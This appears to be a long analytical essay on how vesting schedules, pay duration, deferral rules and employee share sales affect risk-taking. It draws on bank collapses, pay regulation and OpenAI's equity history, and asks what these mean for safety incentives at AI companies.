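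Large shareholders may also affect whether companies make these cuts. In the investment study, the cuts were hard to detect in companies with many large shareholders. Private AI companies tend to have large, well-informed investors, but those investors may want a quick launch themselves, especially if they hope to sell at a higher price in the next funding round.

Sale dates are harder to learn from than vesting dates because the company chooses when to hold a tender offer. It will probably hold one after good news, when investors are keen to buy. Launches would then tend to come shortly before tender offers even if no employee had thought about selling, so the timing alone wouldn't show that the chance to sell had influenced the launches.

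Comparing colleagues would be a better test. If staff need two years' service to sell shares, a company could check whether those who joined 25 months ago gave different advice about a release from those in the same job who joined 23 months ago. After a listing, researchers could also use the dates on which lock-ups end, since companies announce the terms in advance. For example, Anthropic's staff know that a large block of shares becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 results, so researchers could compare decisions made in the months before that report with later ones.

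## Measuring how long pay is deferred

The vesting-date studies track how much of one executive's equity vests in each quarter. A board comparing how long two pay packages defer money needs a single figure for each. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, adapted such a measure from the bond market. A bond's duration is the average time investors wait for its payments, with larger payments given more weight. Pay duration is the same kind of average for a year's pay.

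### The formula

Cash counts as zero years, since the executive has it by the end of the year. A grant of shares or options counts the years until it vests, and each part of the package carries weight in proportion to its value:

Pay duration = (*v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₂*t*₂ + …) ÷ (*C* + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)

*C* is the year's salary and bonus, *v*₁ is the value of the first grant when the company makes it, and *t*₁ is the number of years until that grant vests. Black-Scholes, a standard pricing formula, gives the value of any options.

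An executive who receives $1 million in cash and $1 million in shares that all vest after three years has a pay duration of 1.5 years. If the shares vest in three equal yearly instalments instead, she waits two years for the average share, and her pay duration falls to one year. The average wait for a grant that vests in equal yearly instalments over *t* years is (*t* + 1)/2 years.

### How long American executives wait

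Gopalan and colleagues applied the formula to executives of the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index from 2006 to 2009. Pay duration averaged 1.22 years for all senior executives and 1.44 years for chief executives, according to *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, a summary from Olin Business School, where three of the four researchers worked. These figures are lower than the usual vesting periods of three to five years because many grants vested in instalments and about a quarter of the average executive's pay was cash. The half of executives with longer pay durations averaged about two years, and the other half averaged five months.

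Pay duration tended to be longer at companies with more room to grow, more long-lived assets, higher research spending, lower risk and better recent share performance. Some of these differences were modest. *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, a 2012 draft, found that executives with above-median pay durations worked at companies that spent 2.5% of their assets on R&D, compared with 2.2% for the other executives' companies.

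The draft uses a mathematical model to explain why companies don't defer more pay, even if doing so encourages long-term thinking. In the model, a chief executive chooses how long a project will last and how risky it will be. Paying her only in the long term leads her to choose the more valuable long project, but also to take less risk than shareholders want, because so much of her own money depends on the outcome. Shareholders therefore settle for a mix of short-term and long-term pay. At an AI company, some of the caution that shareholders want to avoid might be good for everyone else.

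Deferral also costs companies money. Executives bear more risk the longer they wait to be paid, so they are likely to ask for higher pay, as *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* points out.

More recent figures suggest that waits are still short. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term investment, put the average at 1.7 years for chief executives in a world share index in *The Risk of Rewards* (2021). At the largest American companies, the standard award is now a performance share, which pays out according to results over three years. Hylas and Sine (2025), in *Pulse on Pay*, found that the vesting schedules of other awards had shortened since 2012, and thought that competition for talent was one likely reason. Only 0.5% of these companies gave chief executives performance awards lasting five years or more in 2025, according to Korn Ferry's *Can Today's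 CEO Pay Reward Long-Term Thinking?*

### Pay duration and flattering accounts

Companies often record profit before they receive the money. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in March, the sale counts towards this year's profit. Accountants call the difference between profit and cash an accrual, and most accruals are legitimate. But a manager who assumes too readily that every customer will pay raises this year's profit at the expense of a later year's. An executive who can sell shares before the bad debts are discovered has a reason to make that assumption.

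Gopalan and colleagues estimated what accruals would be normal for each company, given its industry, size and growth, and treated the remainder as a sign of manipulation. Companies whose chief executives had longer pay durations reported smaller profit-raising accruals. In the draft, an extra 0.97 years of pay duration (one standard deviation) was associated with an 8% reduction in these accruals from the average. The link was stronger at small companies, young companies and those whose shares were hard to trade, where investors are less likely to catch manipulation. Private AI companies are young and their shares are hard to trade, but they are not small.

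This evidence is weaker than the evidence from vesting dates. In the draft's unadjusted comparison, companies whose executives had long pay durations had higher abnormal accruals than those whose executives had short ones. The relationship reversed only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the companies, so the finding depends on those adjustments being right. For example, risky companies may have erratic profits and also pay their executives sooner.

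To deal with this, the researchers used the pay durations of other chief executives in the same city, assuming that neighbours copy each other's contracts but don't affect each other's accounts. This made the estimated effect larger. But executives who copy each other's contracts might also copy each other's accounting habits.

Evidence on how companies treat outsiders bears more directly on safety. *Horizon to Sustainability* reports that companies whose chief executives have longer pay durations perform better on corporate social responsibility. But the longer pay duration may not be the cause, since a company that cares about its reputation might choose both.

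### A package from an AI company

Suppose Ines's company hires a senior researcher, Marek, on $0.4 million in cash and a $4 million share grant that vests over four years with a 12-month cliff. A quarter of the grant vests at month 12 and one forty-eighth vests each month after that. The average share vests after 25.9 months, or 2.16 years. The grant makes up ten elevenths of the package, so Marek's pay duration is 1.96 years.

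Without a cliff, he starts to receive shares after one month, the average share vests after 24.5 months, and his pay duration is 1.86 years, only about five weeks shorter than with the cliff. The difference is small because the cliff delays a quarter of the shares by five and a half months on average, which adds less than a month and a half to the average vesting time for the whole grant.

So, at least by this measure, we can learn little about how far ahead staff look from a change like OpenAI's removal of its cliff. Such a change matters much more for whether they stay. If Marek resigns after 11 months, he leaves with nothing under the 12-month cliff, but with about $917,000 in shares without it.

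Marek's pay duration is longer than the 1.44 years of the average American chief executive in the study. The gap would be wider under the study's own rule, which assumes that instalments arrive yearly and so would count his grant as 2.5 years and his package as 2.27. But part of the gap comes from the mix of pay rather than from slower vesting. Cash is 9% of his package, compared with about 21% of the average chief executive's. If the company paid him $4 million in cash alongside the same grant, his pay duration with the cliff would fall to 1.08 years, even though he would wait just as long for every share.

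The formula assumes that people can sell shares as soon as they vest. At a private company they often can't, so the table also shows how long Marek waits for cash under different rules on sales.

| Terms of Marek's grant | Average wait for the grant | Average wait for the whole package |
|---|---|---|
| **Until shares vest** | | |
| No cliff | 24.5 months | 1.86 years |
| Six-month cliff | 24.8 months | 1.88 years |
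| 12-month cliff | 25.9 months | 1.96 years |
| **Until he can sell** | | |
| All vested shares at month 24, the rest at month 48 | 36 months | 2.73 years |
| 20% of vested shares at month 24, the rest at month 48 | 45.6 months | 3.45 years |
| Nothing until month 48 | 48 months | 3.64 years |

The rules on sales make far more difference than the cliff. If Marek can't sell anything until month 48, he waits 3.64 years for the average dollar of his package. A tender offer halfway through, where he can sell the common limit of 20% of his vested shares, shortens the wait by about ten weeks. If he could sell all his vested shares in that offer, the wait would be almost 11 months shorter.

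These figures assume that Marek knows when he will be able to sell. Staff with double-trigger units don't, because nobody knows when the company will list. Their pay duration depends on when they expect it to list, and two colleagues with identical contracts may reasonably expect different dates. Someone who expects a listing next spring has a shorter horizon than someone who expects to wait five years.

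### When shareholders vote for long-term pay

Pay duration describes a pay package, but it can't show what would happen if a company deferred more pay. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) comes close to an experiment on this question. It compares American companies where shareholders narrowly passed a proposal to give executives more long-term pay, such as shares they can't sell for some years, with companies where a similar proposal narrowly failed. The comparison uses close votes because companies where a proposal wins easily probably differ in other ways from companies where it fails badly. A company where it wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%, so differences that appear after the vote probably result from the proposal passing.

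The study covered 808 proposals between 1997 and 2012. Most failed by a wide margin, but 152 came within ten percentage points of the threshold and 65 came within five. One of the closest, at the telecoms equipment maker Lucent Technologies, passed in 2005 with 50.1% of the vote.

On the day of the vote, a narrow win raised a company's share price by 1.14% compared with a narrow defeat, after adjusting for market movements. Lopsided votes produced almost no reaction, presumably because investors had already guessed the result. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. A simple comparison gave 1.42% for the 65 closest votes and 0.68% for the 152 votes.

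Profits dipped at first, though the dip was small enough to be chance. Two to four years after the vote, return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. R&D rose by about 0.4% of assets, roughly a tenth of its usual level. Companies filed more patents, and other inventors cited them more often. More of the patents were in fields new to the company, and a larger share were either big successes or failures.

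Although the votes were not binding, many boards evidently acted on them, since chief executives' long-term pay rose by about 20% in the year of the vote and by 37% within four years. Its share of total pay rose by about ten percentage points. If the extra awards replaced cash and vested after three years, this would have lengthened pay duration by only 0.3 years.

The change in pay was small for such wide effects, and it may not have caused all of them. Executives who narrowly lose a vote on short-termism learn that their shareholders are watching, and they might invest more for that reason alone. The companies were also large and had activist shareholders, and Flammer and Bansal warn against assuming the results apply elsewhere. The results may be especially hard to apply to AI companies controlled by their founders, because outside shareholders can't easily force a change in pay.

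For AI safety, the kind of investment matters as well as the amount. Longer-term pay led companies to do more research, including riskier research. AI companies spend much of their research budget on making models more capable, so executives with longer horizons might put the extra money there. More encouragingly, the study also found that companies' ratings for their treatment of employees and the environment improved after the votes.

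### Shares that people keep

The formula covers only one year's awards, so it leaves out shares from earlier years. In the draft, Gopalan and colleagues also tried a broader version that included them, counting vested shares as zero years because the executive could sell them at once. In this version, chief executives had *shorter* pay durations than senior executives as a whole (0.46 years against 0.61) because they owned so many vested shares.

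Pay duration is a poor guide to the horizons of people who don't sell, because it measures how soon they can sell, while their horizons depend on how soon they do. An AI company founder with $5 billion of vested shares and no unvested ones would score zero, even if she intended to keep every share for life. A disaster in ten years would cost her far more than it would cost Marek.

A company can narrow the gap by making people hold shares after they vest. In *Computation and Interpretation of Pay Duration Indicator*, FCLTGlobal gives the example of a grant that vests in equal parts over three years, so the average wait is two years. It then adds a rule that the executive must keep vested shares for two more years, and puts the new average at three years. This appears to be a mistake, because the executive would have to wait three, four and five years to sell the three parts, an average of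 four.

### Grants that run down

Marek's pay duration was 1.96 years in the year he joined. In any later year without a new grant, his only new pay is cash, so the formula gives zero. But after two years he still has $2 million of unvested shares if the share price stays steady.

The horizon those shares give him shrinks over time, though less abruptly. After two years, his average wait for an unvested share is 12.5 months. After three years, it is 6.5 months, and he has half as many unvested shares. Companies often counter this with refresher grants, which are further share awards to existing staff. If Marek receives a $1 million refresher grant at the end of his second year and another at the end of his third, each vesting monthly over four years, his average wait stays at about 16 months.

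So two AI companies could offer new recruits the same package and still give their experienced staff very different time horizons, which a comparison of job offers would not show. Refresher grants may also make staff less willing to object to a release, if they think their managers will remember the objection when deciding who gets a grant.

### Harms that arrive after the shares have vested

Pay duration is an average, so it can be the same for two people whose shares vest at different times. Suppose one engineer receives all her pay in shares that vest after two years, and another receives half at once and half after four years. Both have a pay duration of two years. If they sell as soon as they can and an accident happens in year three, the first engineer loses nothing, while the second still has half her shares at stake. For a rare disaster, the amount of pay still at stake when it might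 happen is a more useful measure than the average.

By that test, ordinary vesting schedules offer little protection. Marek's original grant is three-quarters vested after three years and fully vested after four. Such schedules are short even for ordinary business projects. In the Olin summary, Gopalan says that projects typically take five to ten years to pay off, much longer than executives wait for their shares. His co-author Anjan Thakor argues that boards should match the wait for pay to the project's payback period, so that someone building a telecoms network with a 15-year payback waits longer than someone selling consumer electronics.

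In 2017, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, proposed paying chief executives a substantial part of their income in shares that they could not sell for at least five years, and preferably ten, even if they resigned (FCLTGlobal, *The CEO Shareholder*, 2023). Few companies have followed. ISS-Corporate's *Performance-Based Compensation vs. Extended Vesting* describes awards with unusually long vesting periods as a small and shrinking part of the market.

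With a ten-year lock on his whole grant, Marek would wait about nine years for the average dollar of his package, and an accident in year eight would lower the value of all his shares. But he would probably value the grant much less, since FCLTGlobal notes that executives heavily discount pay that arrives far in the future. If only one AI company imposed such a lock, it might have to offer far more shares to compete with a rival whose grants vest monthly. An accident in year twelve would still cost Marek nothing if he had sold his shares in year ten, unless the buyers had seen the danger and paid him less.

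## Bear Stearns and Lehman: executives who had already cashed out

Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two American investment banks, generally made executives wait five years to sell the shares they received as pay. That is longer than the usual vesting schedule at an AI company, and it should have encouraged the executives to look further ahead. But both banks became heavily involved in the market for repackaged loans and collapsed in 2008. Bear Stearns sold itself cheaply to JPMorgan in March, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September.

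The chief executives of both banks seemed to have lost their fortunes, as their shareholders had. James Cayne of Bear Stearns received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million in January 2007. Richard Fuld's Lehman shares, worth $931 million at their peak, ended up worth almost nothing. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' risk-taking, because nobody would knowingly gamble away so much money.

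### What the executives took out

The legal scholars Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) thought this story left out the years before the collapse. In *The Wages of Failure*, they added up the cash bonuses and share sales of each bank's top five executives from 2000 to 2008, then subtracted the value of what the executives had owned at the start.

| Millions of January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Cayne alone | Lehman, top five | Fuld alone |
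|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 88 | 164 | 62 |
| Share sales, less the cost of buying shares | 1,106 | 289 | 850 | 461 |
| Shares left after the collapse | 29 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,462 | 388 | 1,014 | 523 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 360 | 601 | 301 |
| Net gain | 664 | 28 | 413 | 222 |

The true gains may be larger, because the study counted missing pay records as zero. But it also did not account for what the executives could have earned by investing their starting wealth elsewhere. Shareholders who held their shares throughout the period lost most of their money.

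The executives also kept their bonuses. Bear Stearns based its 2006 awards partly on record earnings and a 37% rise in the share price, but neither bank's pay terms required anyone to repay a bonus when the profits turned into losses.

The five-year wait did little to stop long-serving executives from selling, because a new batch of shares became available to them every year. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise much sooner if the share price rose enough, which usually happened within a year. Both chief executives sold shares in every year of the period.

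Only sales made after a decision could have influenced it. If the decisions that sank the banks date from 2004 onwards, for example, only sales from 2004 to 2007 matter. These came to about $388 million at Bear Stearns and $536 million at Lehman, well below the totals in the table but still very large.

Cayne is a weaker example of early cashing out than three of his senior colleagues. He sold 2.7 million shares from 2000 to 2007 and still had 5.7 million in 2008, while the three colleagues together sold 4.8 times as many shares as they kept.

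### What the chief executives lost

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, looked at 95 American banks and other lenders. They calculated how much each chief executive would have gained from a 1% rise in the share price at the end of 2006. The median was about $0.5 million. They then followed the companies' shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if large shareholdings made chief executives careful. An extra standard deviation on this measure was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the bank's size and other differences. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned had no clear relationship with returns, so the evidence that big stakes did harm depends on the measure, but neither measure suggests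 that they helped. Large cash bonuses and options weren't clearly linked to worse returns either.

The chief executives did not sell in time to avoid losses either. They lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares by the end of 2008, though the median loss was only $5.1 million. Most of the losses were on shares they had kept, and more than three quarters of the executives reported no sales at all. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price, and found none. They concluded that the executives had probably taken risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders.

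*Lucian Bebchuk's Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis*, part of a later debate hosted by the World Bank, argued that the study was not a good basis for rejecting the idea that poor incentives had contributed to the crisis. One difficulty is that the study measures the size of a person's stake but not how soon he can sell it.

Kolasinski and Yang (2018), in *Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown*, measured how soon chief executives' contracts allowed them to sell. Companies whose chief executives could sell more of their holdings sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). These companies were also more likely to get into financial distress, had lower risk-adjusted returns in the crisis, and paid more in fines and settlements for subprime fraud.

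This is the most direct evidence from the crisis that early selling matters, but it is only a correlation. A board that lets its chief executive sell quickly may also be relaxed about risk.

### How both accounts can be true

The two sets of figures cover different periods, so Fuld could lose over $900 million between early 2007 and September 2008 and still finish $222 million ahead of where he was in 2000.

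An executive who lost heavily in a collapse could still have had a reason to take the risk. Suppose a bank adopts a strategy that raises its share price by 20% at once but creates a 5% chance of ruin every year, which buyers of the shares don't notice. An owner who keeps her shares for ten years has about a 60% chance of escaping ruin, so on average she ends up with 28% less than she would have without the strategy. An executive who sells a fifth of his shares at the end of each of the next five years ends up 3% better off on average. But if the bank collapses in the second year, he loses the four fifths of his shares that he still holds.

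Anyone who looked only at his losses would conclude that he had every reason to be careful.

The shares that executives kept are therefore good evidence of what they expected in 2007, but not of the risks they had been willing to accept a few years earlier. At least 4.6 million of Fuld's 10.8 million shares had vested by January 2008, and he sold none of his holding before the bankruptcy, so he is very unlikely to have thought that Lehman was about to fail.

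Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives didn't see the collapse coming. They argue that the executives' pay gave them a reason to take excessive risks, but say they haven't shown that anyone acted on it. An executive who saw no danger would have made the same choices under any pay scheme. All the executives would also have been much richer if their banks had survived.

Overconfidence seems the better explanation for Cayne, who kept about two thirds of his shares. For the executives who sold most of theirs, the figures fit either explanation.

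### Rules on bankers' pay

Governments changed the rules on pay while this argument was still unsettled. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published principles for bankers' pay in 2009, and many countries turned them into law. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) describes the main tools. Under deferral, a bank holds back part of a bonus for several years. With a "malus" term, it can cancel the part it has held back if big losses or misconduct come to light, and with a clawback term it can reclaim money it has already paid. In Britain, banks must also pay at least half of a bonus in shares or something similar.

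British banks covered by the full rules at first had to defer at least 40% of a bonus for three years or more, and in 2016 regulators raised the minimum to five or seven years for some senior staff. In October 2025 they cut it to four years for everyone covered. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) explains that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years had come to light within four years, but less than half within three. About 30% therefore took longer to emerge than the new minimum deferral period. Regulators expect banks to stop payments during an investigation and to claw back bonuses for some of these cases.

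There isn't much evidence that the rules made banks safer. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied Britain's first pay code, introduced in 2010. Afterwards, British banks' contribution to the risk of a wider financial crisis rose, but by less than that of other British companies. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, write that British banks did no better than American or other European banks, possibly because other countries were tightening their rules at the same time.

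The code may also have made chief executives more likely to leave. Kleymenova and Tuna found more voluntary departures at British banks than at other British companies. Bebchuk and colleagues had warned that making executives keep their shares until they retire could cause a similar problem, since those with the most shares would have the strongest reason to leave. They suggested letting executives sell only a small part of their holdings each year, perhaps 10%.

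Banks can also offset a rule by changing the rest of the pay package (*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). Sakalauskaite and Harris found signs of this at six large British banks. When the 2016 rules lengthened deferral for some senior staff, their total pay rose more than their colleagues'. The banks had been deferring slightly more of these people's bonuses than the law required, and that extra amount then fell by nearly half.

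In a theoretical model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, very strict deferral rules backfire. Moderate rules reliably make managers work harder to control risk only if those managers have good enough opportunities elsewhere. Many senior AI researchers have such opportunities, so the model offers some support for moderate deferral at AI companies.

More recent evidence concerns the size of bonuses rather than their timing. European rules had capped bankers' bonuses at one or two times their fixed pay, and Britain scrapped the cap in October 2023. De Angelis and colleagues found that top managers' bonuses and other variable pay at British banks then rose by about 32% relative to those at EU banks. British banks borrowed more and their shares became more sensitive to market swings, but there was little sign that rare, severe losses had become more likely. Two years may be too short to tell, and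 stricter rules on banks' finances may have limited the danger.

### Where banks differ from AI companies

Banks run mostly on borrowed money. At the end of 2006, the average bank in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had about $6.70 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. A 7% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out the shareholders and left lenders to bear any further loss. Since shareholders keep the gains from a successful gamble but bear only part of the loss from a failed one, a chief executive who acts in their interest may take *more* risk. This could be why large shareholdings didn't protect banks in the crisis.

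Shareholders in an AI company with little debt have less reason to gamble at lenders' expense. But tying staff's financial interests more closely to shareholders' would still not account for the harm an accident could do to everyone else.

Governments also insure bank deposits and sometimes rescue banks. Of the 98 companies in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's initial sample, 54 received money from the US government's rescue programme. Depositors and lenders who expect the government to protect them have less reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank. AI companies have no equivalent of deposit insurance, so their lenders should have more reason to watch for risks, at least those that threaten repayment. A government might still rescue an AI company it considered too important to lose.

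The banks' losses also came quickly. Bear Stearns collapsed 14 months after its share price peaked, and Lehman 19 months after. Most of the executives who had run the two banks for years were still there and held large amounts of stock, including awards they weren't yet allowed to sell. Even setting aside harms so large that no wealth would survive them, a bad safety decision at an AI company could take much longer to cause an accident, and by then even a five-year wait to sell shares might have ended.

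## OpenAI: from profit participation units to a $7 billion buyback

Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman generally had to wait five years before they could sell shares they received as pay. OpenAI's early staff held a claim on future profits, which in theory could take much longer to pay out. OpenAI hoped to make those profits once it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But it also arranged for staff with two years' service to sell their claims to investors, which could bring them millions of dollars.

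### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to offer. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board that could take investors' money and pay staff in something like start-up shares. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could receive profits only up to a limit, and the nonprofit would get the rest.

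OpenAI agreed on the limit with each partner in advance. For first-round investors, it was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

OpenAI gave staff profit participation units, which The Information described as essentially rights to the company's future profits. Unlike options, the units cost nothing to exercise. Holders usually pay capital gains tax when they sell them, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from the wealth adviser Aspiriant. If OpenAI never made a profit, any units that staff kept would pay them nothing.

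Once an employee's units had vested, she had to wait for OpenAI either to distribute profits or to arrange a sale, and had little say over either. Only directors with no financial stake could vote on payouts. Every holder also signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

Someone who planned to keep her units until the profits arrived would have had a very long time horizon, because any disaster before then could have made them worthless.

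### Does a cap dull the pull of extreme profits?

Suppose Ines's $400,000 grant had consisted of units that could pay her at most ten times that amount, or $4 million. People weighing job offers from OpenAI shared the tenfold figure, but it may be wrong. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that pieced together the rules for investors, could not establish how staff equity worked.

Her company can launch a new model carefully, which leaves the company's value unchanged, or rush the launch, which has a 40% chance of tripling that value and a 60% chance of destroying it. The table shows what her units would be worth on average under each choice.

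| Value of her units now | After a careful launch | After a rushed launch, no cap | After a rushed launch, $4 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.48 million | $0.48 million |
| $2 million | $2 million | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $4.8 million | $1.6 million |

Without a cap, rushing raises her expected payout however much her units are worth. The cap changes this once they are worth more than $1.6 million, because it removes part of her gain and none of her loss, so rushing no longer raises her expected payout. In this example the cap has no effect while the company is small and makes her more careful as it grows, which is probably when its mistakes could do the most harm.

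But the table assumes that she keeps her units until the result of the launch is known. Units that have reached the cap can only lose value, so she would want to sell all of them as soon as she could. After that, she would lose no money however the launch turned out. A cap therefore makes people more careful while they have to hold their units, but it also gives them another reason to sell when they can.

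The profit cap also has to be low enough to matter. As early as 2019, Vice's *OpenAI’s mission to benefit humanity now includes seeking profit* complained that the limits were barely limits. Microsoft, the largest investor, seems to have agreed. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* describes documents from a lawsuit in which the co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's first $1 billion could earn up to 20 times that amount. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that it was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

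Later caps were lower. Microsoft could earn six times the $2 billion it invested in 2021 and, initially, six times the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023. But the 2023 cap was to rise by 20% a year, which would double it in less than four years. In total, outside investors could receive $261 billion before they reached their caps, and until then the nonprofit's share of profits was only 2%.

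Any profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The directors couldn't keep this money for themselves, but a risky plan might still have tempted a director who wanted to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on good causes.

People also had to believe that the cap would last. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change the structure, and in October 2025 it abolished the caps. Its valuation that month was $500 billion, up from about $27 billion in the spring of 2023. Some of that increase was new investors' money, so the value of each unit grew by less, but a tenfold cap would probably have begun to limit what early staff could earn.

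### What the units became

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit company as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake now owns the same type of ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held 47%.

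A former unit holder now gains from any rise in OpenAI's value, however large, and is no longer forced to sell when she reaches a limit. In Ines's example, this brings back the temptation to rush, but it also gives her a reason to keep her shares. Which effect is stronger depends on how much she sells.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a rise that large from the $500 billion valuation would make OpenAI worth over $5 trillion. The warrant creates a far longer horizon than any staff grant. But it pays nothing for moderate success, so it rewards taking big risks as well as being patient.

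### Who could sell, and how much

Until OpenAI goes public, its staff need the company's cooperation to sell their equity. A company called Aestas managed the sales, and its documents gave OpenAI wide powers over people who left. OpenAI could buy back a leaver's units at any time for their "fair market value", according to Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report. That alarmed former employees, who had told the tax authorities that the units' fair market value was zero when they received them. OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or required anyone to sell it for nothing.

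Vox reported that the documents also gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in a sale. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to bar departing employees from these sales if they refused to sign.

OpenAI had completed three sales by June 2024, the first in mid-2021. Former employees typically sold months after current staff, and those who had joined competitors had to deal with buyers separately. OpenAI said it had to share confidential information with everyone in the same offer and did not want competitors to see it. In June 2024, after criticism, it promised current and former staff equal access, as Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes.

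| Date | Valuation | Amount | Buyer | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | About $27 billion | Undisclosed | Thrive Capital and others | Staff, then leavers | Usually $10 million, or $2 million for leavers |
| November 2023–March 2024 | $86 billion | Up to $1 billion or more | Group led by Thrive | Staff, then leavers | Usually $10 million, or $2 million for leavers |
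| December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | Staff and leavers who received units over two years earlier | $10 million, with at least $2 million for leavers |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Group including Thrive, SoftBank and Dragoneer | Staff and leavers with two years' service | $30 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI itself | Current and former staff | Undisclosed |

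SoftBank also made a separate $1 billion purchase at a $300 billion valuation, according to Clark (2025) in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. By June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. The August buyback took the total above $16 billion.

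About 400 current and former employees qualified for the December 2024 sale, at a company with more than 2,000 staff. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that current employees still had priority if there were too many sellers, despite the promise of equal access. It also notes that Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic leaders seemed to qualify, if they still owned any OpenAI shares.

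OpenAI limited sales to a dollar amount rather than the more common 20% of a person's vested shares, so the fraction someone could sell depended on the size of her holding.

An employee with a fully vested 0.01% of OpenAI holds $8.6 million in shares at the $86 billion valuation, so she can sell everything under a $10 million limit. At $157 billion, she can sell 64% under the same limit. At $500 billion, she can sell 60% under the new $30 million limit. For Ines, an extra safety test stopped being worth the money once she planned to sell more than a third of her shares. This employee could have sold well over a third in any of the three sales. Someone with ten times her stake could have sold only about 6% in either of the last two.

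So the limits restrained the largest holders, who are more likely to be senior people with a say in safety decisions, but barely affected many others.

How much people sold is less clear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* reports that about 75 of the roughly 600 sellers in October 2025 reached the $30 million limit. Those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion of shares in total, which leaves an average of roughly $8 million for each of the other sellers. Some of the others may have sold all their shares, while some may have chosen to keep most of them.

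### A boardroom crisis with a sale pending

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The decision was at least partly about safety. Tasha McCauley, a director, later agreed under oath that six incidents listed by a lawyer had contributed to it. In the testimony Heath reproduces, four of them concern safety reviews or Altman's alleged delay in adding a safety expert to the board. One was his failure to tell the board that OpenAI had released a test of its GPT-4 model in India without a joint safety review.

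OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares at the time. Thrive was leading a purchase at a valuation of about $86 billion, three times the valuation in a similar sale six months earlier. It expected to complete the purchase as soon as the following month. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price.

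On Monday staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned late on Tuesday, and The Information reported that the share sale was back on track. Staff then had until January 5 to decide whether to sell, a month longer than planned, according to HRKatha.

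Money mattered to some of the staff. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose many millions of dollars in equity, according to DailyAI's summary of the interviews, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). A former employee called the letter "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Many staff did not want to work at Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic, and those ready to leave would have preferred other AI start-ups.

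These few anonymous remarks don't show how 700 people decided to sign. Signing also became easier as more people did it. The last hundred to sign took little risk and might have stood out if they had refused.

There is also evidence of loyalty. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, describes signatories whose right to stay in the United States depended on their jobs. Their signatures are better evidence than praise for Altman because these people had something to lose, although Microsoft's offer made them less likely to be left without work.

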